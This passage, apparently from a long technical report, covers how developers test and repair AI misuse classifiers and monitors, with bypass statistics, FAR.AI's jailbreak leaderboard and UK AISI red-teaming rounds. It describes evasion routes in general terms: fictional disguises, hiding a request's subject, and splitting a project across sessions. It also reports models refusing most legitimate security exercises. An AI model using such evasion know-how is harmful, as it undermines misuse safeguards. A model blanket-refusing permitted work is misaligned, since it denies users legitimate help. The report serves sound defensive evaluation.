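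Refusals fell by less than the 87% Anthropic reports, which comes from comparing the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The 2025 figure was the increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations, with classifiers for chemical weapons only, while the newer one is the share of a month's traffic that the system flagged in a trial. The final system refused about 32% less than the researchers' separate-reading system, which refused 0.073%, but more than both intermediate systems. Anthropic's post also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes every flagged query, even any that were flagged correctly.

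Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk bypass, which took 30 hours, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. This is encouraging, but with so few bypasses, chance could explain the improvement. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

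Pooling the results of the three systems that read whole exchanges gives firmer evidence. Together they had eight high-risk bypasses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the one that did not. If there were no real difference, a gap this large in that direction would appear by chance a little less than once in twenty times. The comparison is rougher because the researchers changed the rewards and half the questions partway through. Reading question and answer together probably helped, but the figures are weak evidence about which of the three newer systems is hardest to break.

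### OpenAI's layered monitors

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document published with the model in August 2025, describes a two-tier classifier cascade for biology. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model identifies which category it falls into in a written list of biological threats, and that category determines whether the user may see it. The system runs on all traffic to the GPT-5 reasoning models and checks user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

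| Tier | Share of target content caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

A wrong flag from the topic classifier only wastes computing time, but one from the monitor can block a legitimate answer, and about a third of the monitor's flags on this test were wrong. OpenAI says it accepted these errors to catch more dangerous content. It also deliberately chose hard examples, including bypasses that had fooled an earlier monitor and borderline cases, so neither column measures how the monitor performs on ordinary traffic.

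A topic filter may catch new techniques that a filter looking for attacks would miss, because a prompt can be unlike anything in the training data and still be recognisably about biology. However, it also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second tier, which takes more compute. As with any first stage, content that gets past the filter, in this case by hiding its subject, never reaches the monitor.

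The non-profit FAR.AI spent 80 hours testing GPT-5 and found a possible way past the whole safeguard system, but it made the model's answers much worse. The UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the monitors, found several bypasses of the model's trained refusals, one of which also evaded every other layer. OpenAI wrote that this last bypass was "being patched", so its response seems to have been closer to a narrow fix than to Anthropic's restructuring.

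By 2026 OpenAI had extended the approach to cybersecurity. The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual users and access based on trust. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read the model's internal state as Anthropic's probes do. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, the system pauses an answer when it detects a suspicious pattern, and a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. This lets the activation classifier react early without blocking answers on its own.

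OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of these models, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It concedes that they also hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. Without a false-positive rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the tenfold increase comes from better detection and how much from a lower threshold for blocking. *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the UK institute found universal bypasses of GPT-5.6's safeguards despite the extra layers.

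For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the company's set of cyber bypass attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share left for the other layers to catch therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. The number of successful attacks may not fall by as much, because layers often fail on the same cases. A disguise that gets past the model may also get past the classifiers.

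OpenAI runs a separate monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by Astra itself. It covers all public use of the model with tools, at what OpenAI calls a "significant compute cost".

### Monitoring across many requests

An exchange classifier still reads one conversation at a time. A user can spread a project over several conversations, each harmless by itself, or try hundreds of wordings until one works. According to Anthropic, government testers had produced a universal bypass with automated tools by September 2025. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. Automated attacks usually leave many failed attempts in the logs, even if the classifier misses the one that works.

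Suppose an ordinary user sends 200 requests a week and the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of them. That user would average 0.1 flags a week, and if flags are independent, the chance of five or more is about one in 13 million. An attacker who sends 200 requests and has only 5% of them flagged would average ten flags and have a 97% chance of at least five. Five flags in a week are therefore much stronger evidence of an attack than a single flag. Cunningham and colleagues used a similar signal to count genuine attack attempts in their bounty programmes, including only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused.

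Requests that the classifier allowed can also be evidence that a user is an attacker. If a score just below the threshold is three times as common among attackers as among other users, one such score is weak evidence, but ten independent ones multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, the probability for this user rises to about 37%, which is too low for an automatic ban but high enough for human review.

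The independence assumption is the weak point. A toxicologist may have 5% of their requests flagged every week because of their job, and a simple count can't distinguish them from the attacker. This kind of monitoring therefore needs human reviewers, or a record of which users the developer has already verified.

OpenAI explicitly relies on account flags and bans as a defense. It says that creating the UK institute's bypass of GPT-5 would have raised numerous flags and eventually led to a ban. This is a reasonable argument that it is hard to discover a bypass unnoticed. The argument is weaker once the bypass exists, because someone who learns the finished technique from another person can use it on a new account with no history of flags.

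In the same system card, OpenAI acknowledges that users might combine harmless pieces of information from several sessions into something dangerous. It rated this risk as low because novices had gained no significant help in its tests, but a year later it improved how Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations. For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI now gives the monitors more context and has the model refuse a broader range of requests, so a user's history affects what the model will answer as well as whether the user keeps the account.

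Counting flags by account fails when one account serves thousands of people. A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models sends all its customers' requests through its own account, so one attacker's flags are hard to pick out from everyone else's traffic. OpenAI therefore lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user, and may cut off a company that declines to use these identifiers and gets repeated requests for harmful biological information.

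## Testing whether a repaired classifier holds

After retraining or rebuilding a classifier, a developer still has to test whether the repair worked. A single block rate isn't enough, because it covers only one kind of attempt. There is also no agreed way to judge whether a model's safeguards are effective, as the research organisation GovAI points out in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Developers mostly choose their own tests, so readers need to know what each test measures.

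### Four questions and their tests

Take again the crossword assistant that gave away solutions inside made-up stories, once the developer has retrained its classifier.

| Question | Test | In the crossword example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fix stop the reported technique? | Repeat the reported prompts, then use the same technique for other harmful requests | The same kind of story, with clues the training data left out |
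| Does it stop close variants? | Ask people who haven't seen the training data to alter the technique | A poem or a film script, or a story in Welsh |
| Does it stop unrelated techniques? | Run a broad collection of other bypasses, and let skilled attackers try whatever they like | Anything that involves no story |
| Does it preserve earlier protection and harmless use? | Run the old and new versions on the same stored bypasses and harmless requests, and compare verdicts | Last year's bypasses, and stories that ask for nothing forbidden |

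A narrow fix should pass every test except the third. A redesign should do better on the third as well.

OpenAI ran a test of the first kind before it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal bypasses, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a collection of security tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the bypass and 83.6% without it, so the bypass barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the bypass succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after further repairs. The retest is good evidence that OpenAI stopped this attack, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop an altered version.

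Testers need variants of well-known bypasses because developers often block the exact wording of the originals. As described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues took general ideas from public sources when they assembled attacks at FAR.AI, but wrote new prompts because they thought the published ones had probably stopped working.

To check whether a repair has increased false positives, a developer learns most from the harmless requests on which the old and new versions disagree. Suppose they disagree on 18 of 10,000 such requests, with the new version blocking 14 and the old one blocking the other 4. If both versions were equally strict, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the new version would block 14 or more of the 18 only 1.5% of the time. False positives have therefore probably risen, even though the measured rate has changed by only 0.1 percentage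 points.

### What a test with no failures can prove

Suppose testers make *n* attempts against a repaired classifier and none gets through. If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

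Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the classifier could still let through up to 1% of such attempts. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*:

| Independent tests | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A developer would therefore need about 300 independent attempts with no failures to support a claim like Anthropic's "over 99%" for its June fix. The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's result of 0% and to tests on harmless requests. If a classifier wrongly blocks none of 5,000 ordinary conversations, its false-positive rate on such conversations could still be 0.06%.

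Testers can easily overstate *n*. Ten rewordings each of 30 requests make 300 prompts, but if the classifier treats all ten rewordings of a request alike, those prompts amount to only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10%.

Grading errors weaken a clean result too. If the grader misses a share *m* of the successful bypasses, testers record successes at a rate of only *p*(1 − *m*), so the bound becomes

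$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-m)}$$

The automated graders that Timm and colleagues used missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers confirmed. At that miss rate, 300 tests with no detected successes rule out failure rates above 1.3% rather than 1%.

### Attackers who adapt to the fix

The bound describes an average over the kind of attempt that the testers sampled, but an attacker doesn't sample at random. Suppose the retrained crossword classifier misses one story in a thousand, and every story it misses is written as a letter. A test with 300 random stories has a 74% chance of finding no failures, and the testers could correctly report a failure rate below 1%. A user who notices that letters get past the classifier would get a solution nearly every time.

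*aiXamine* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. The researchers scored language models out of 100 on resistance to two collections of fixed attacks, and to PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps revising an attack in response to the target's answers. These are some of the results:

| Model | Fixed attacks, first collection | Fixed attacks, second collection | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
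| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |
| Claude-4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |

All five models look about equally safe against fixed attacks, but their scores against PAIR range from 20 to 99. PAIR is only one adaptive method, so even a score of 99 is little evidence that a model would withstand a skilled person who has a week to attack it.

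Testers often report the hours or dollars needed to find a working bypass, because no single failure rate describes how a classifier performs against an attacker who adapts. A successful repair should raise that figure. If each new bypass takes no longer to find than the last, the developer is fixing individual bypasses without making the system harder to break.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026

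FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates this cost for fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

They tested each attack on harmful requests in five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they worked in three stages:

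1. Try the attack on 8 requests in each subject, and continue with a subject if at least 4 succeed.
2. Try it on 24 other requests in that subject, and continue if at least half succeed.
3. Try it on the full set of 72 requests. If at least 75% succeed, which means 54 of them, the attack counts as a universal bypass.

The first stage rarely discards effective attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests passes 97% of the time, while one that works on 25% passes 11% of the time.

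| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one subject. The expert mostly did better where random search already did well, so a developer could use low-effort random attacks to learn where its safeguards are weak. The researchers found no universal bypass of the older Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

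The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be an accident of sampling. But the zeros don't rule out universal bypasses. By the rule of three, even if none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, up to 0.3% of all combinations could be, or 300,000 of 100 million. The graders' misses also raise the success rate an attack needs to meet the 75% standard. If they missed 23.6% of successes on every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%, and one that worked on 80% would not count.

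Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adapts to the target's answers, because these methods required too many resources to run at this scale. They did not check whether the models' dangerous answers were accurate. Their test therefore measures how often safeguards fail better than it measures how much help an attacker would get.

### What the cost estimates mean

The $58 and $278 figures are what FAR.AI spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal bypasses it found. Timm and colleagues consider this too crude, because it counts near-copies of one attack separately and ignores an attacker's cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. Their second estimate, which corrects for both problems, is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the subject, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither range includes biology, where random search found nothing against either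 model.

The two methods disagree about which subject is weakest. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $24 in cyber, the cheapest of its subjects. By the second estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four subjects in which random search succeeded. The order of the models, however, stayed the same whenever the researchers changed their assumptions.

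FAR.AI found no universal bypass for Fable 5, so its $14,200 figure is an estimate. It used the rule of three to calculate the least an attacker using its method would probably have to spend if a universal bypass exists. Grok 4.5 gets the same figure in biology because random search found no universal bypass there either. The figure therefore reflects how long FAR.AI searched, and can't show whether Fable 5 is any harder to break than Grok 4.5 in biology.

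All these estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. Someone without them would have to build them or work by hand.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. A model meets the standard if none of the listed techniques, or easily found combinations of them, reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that any developer could meet the standard with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly. These include filters on requests and answers, and monitors on the model's reasoning or internal activations.

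FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It shows whether well-known methods can break a model, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to less common ones. Such a collection is a practical way for a developer to run the third test on a repaired classifier, especially if the developer also ran it before the repair.

A comparison of two Grok versions shows why such a test should cover several subjects. The expert found ten universal bypasses in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. Someone who looked only at biology would have concluded that Grok had become safer, but the expert found at least as many universal bypasses against the newer model in each of the other four subjects. This isn't a clean test of a repair, because the models differ in many ways and it's unclear what SpaceXAI changed.

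Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. This is plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced such systems in mid-2025. But the researchers tested each model through its API, so they could not measure what each layer contributed.

FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. It plans to update the leaderboard as developers release new models.

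### What the leaderboard leaves out: legitimate work

A model that refused everything would top a ranking based only on bypasses. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports both refusals and solutions on Cybench, a set of exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system, as students do in security competitions. Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before taking any action. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% and solved the rest. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1%.

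Most of these refusals probably follow the developers' own rules. Anthropic intends to block exploit writing and penetration testing on Fable 5, and the exercises resemble both. The refusals show how much legitimate training the rules exclude, which a false-positive rate would not measure.

GPT-5.5 did nearly all the exercises, yet FAR.AI's test found no universal bypass for it. This may mean that a model can resist common attacks without refusing most security work. FAR.AI's attacks may instead be too weak to distinguish between the two OpenAI models, which seems likely because government testers broke the safeguards on both.

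### The universal bypasses of GPT-5.6 Sol

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds before the model launched on 9 July 2026. OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal bypasses in cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long automated tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and did not seem to weaken the model's hacking ability. OpenAI does not describe the methods.

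FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July and found nothing. Both results can be right, for several reasons:

- UK AISI's staff could adapt to each block, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance.
- UK AISI had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of its monitor and live classifier labels, none of which an ordinary attacker would have.
- OpenAI had worked on the specific bypasses that UK AISI reported by the time FAR.AI began.
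- FAR.AI sent single chat messages, sometimes with a prepared follow-up. UK AISI also had the model carry out long tasks with tools.

On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that the most recent universal bypass of a leading model had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They may have meant UK AISI's findings or a later bypass. Gleave also co-wrote the leaderboard paper, so he evidently did not treat the zero it reported as proof that the model was secure.

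UK AISI had privileged access, so its speed is a poor estimate of how fast a criminal could do the same. Its findings are still strong evidence that the weaknesses existed, and an outsider with more time might find them. OpenAI's figures also suggest that cyber was the weaker area. On its deliberately hard test sets, the full monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology content but only 80.6% of the dangerous cyber content. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough.

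### OpenAI's rounds with government testers

OpenAI and the government institutes had worked this way since 2025, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and log in to websites for its user, and found two security flaws. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other sites.

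OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. That is much faster than the classifier repairs described so far, probably because programmers can correct ordinary software flaws directly.

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biology safeguards took longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The institute could use unreleased prototypes and models without some of their safeguards, and OpenAI switched off account bans for the testers. They produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to three kinds of repair:

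- changes to the product, including settings that had let harmful content in or out without any moderation check;
- corrections to how the system enforced its policies;
- further training for some of the classifiers.

OpenAI also kept the universal bypasses that UK AISI had found against its monitors and tested later versions against them. This is the first of the four tests, and it is also part of the fourth whenever a newer version has to pass it again.

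These rounds also included the harder tests, because UK AISI kept attacking after each repair. According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, a universal bypass of the full system required sophisticated techniques. UK AISI welcomed the companies' accounts of the collaboration and referred readers to them.

Independent confirmation has been harder to find since then. UK AISI also found a universal bypass of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI updated its safeguards, but the news site Guavy reported that nobody had verified that the update worked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it reproduced the bypasses UK AISI found and worked to block them before launch. OpenAI does not report any UK AISI test of the final version, and the institute expects more testing to reveal similar bypasses.

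| Tester and system | What the tester found | OpenAI's response | Outside check of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | Two software flaws that allowed a hijacking attack | Fixed within one business day | None reported |
| UK AISI, biology safeguards (May–August 2025) | More than a dozen vulnerabilities | Product changes, policy enforcement, classifier training | Repeated attacks by UK AISI, which found the system stronger |
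| UK AISI, GPT-5.5 (2026) | A universal bypass | Updated safeguards | Unverified |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.6 (2026) | Universal cyber bypasses in every round | Work to block the reported bypasses | None reported for the launch version |

The table is not evidence of a decline from 2025 to 2026, because the 2025 rounds concerned biology, where a dangerous answer may be easier to recognise than in security work, and the later models were more capable. When judging a repair, the important difference is who tested it last. A developer can replay a reported bypass to confirm that it has stopped working, but the person who found it also knows which similar variations looked promising and can try those first.

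Four private testing groups also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month before launch, with similar access to its safeguards. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found. It planned to keep running automated attacks after launch, which could reveal weaknesses introduced by later updates. The results of both the automated attacks and the outside tests apply only to the version tested.
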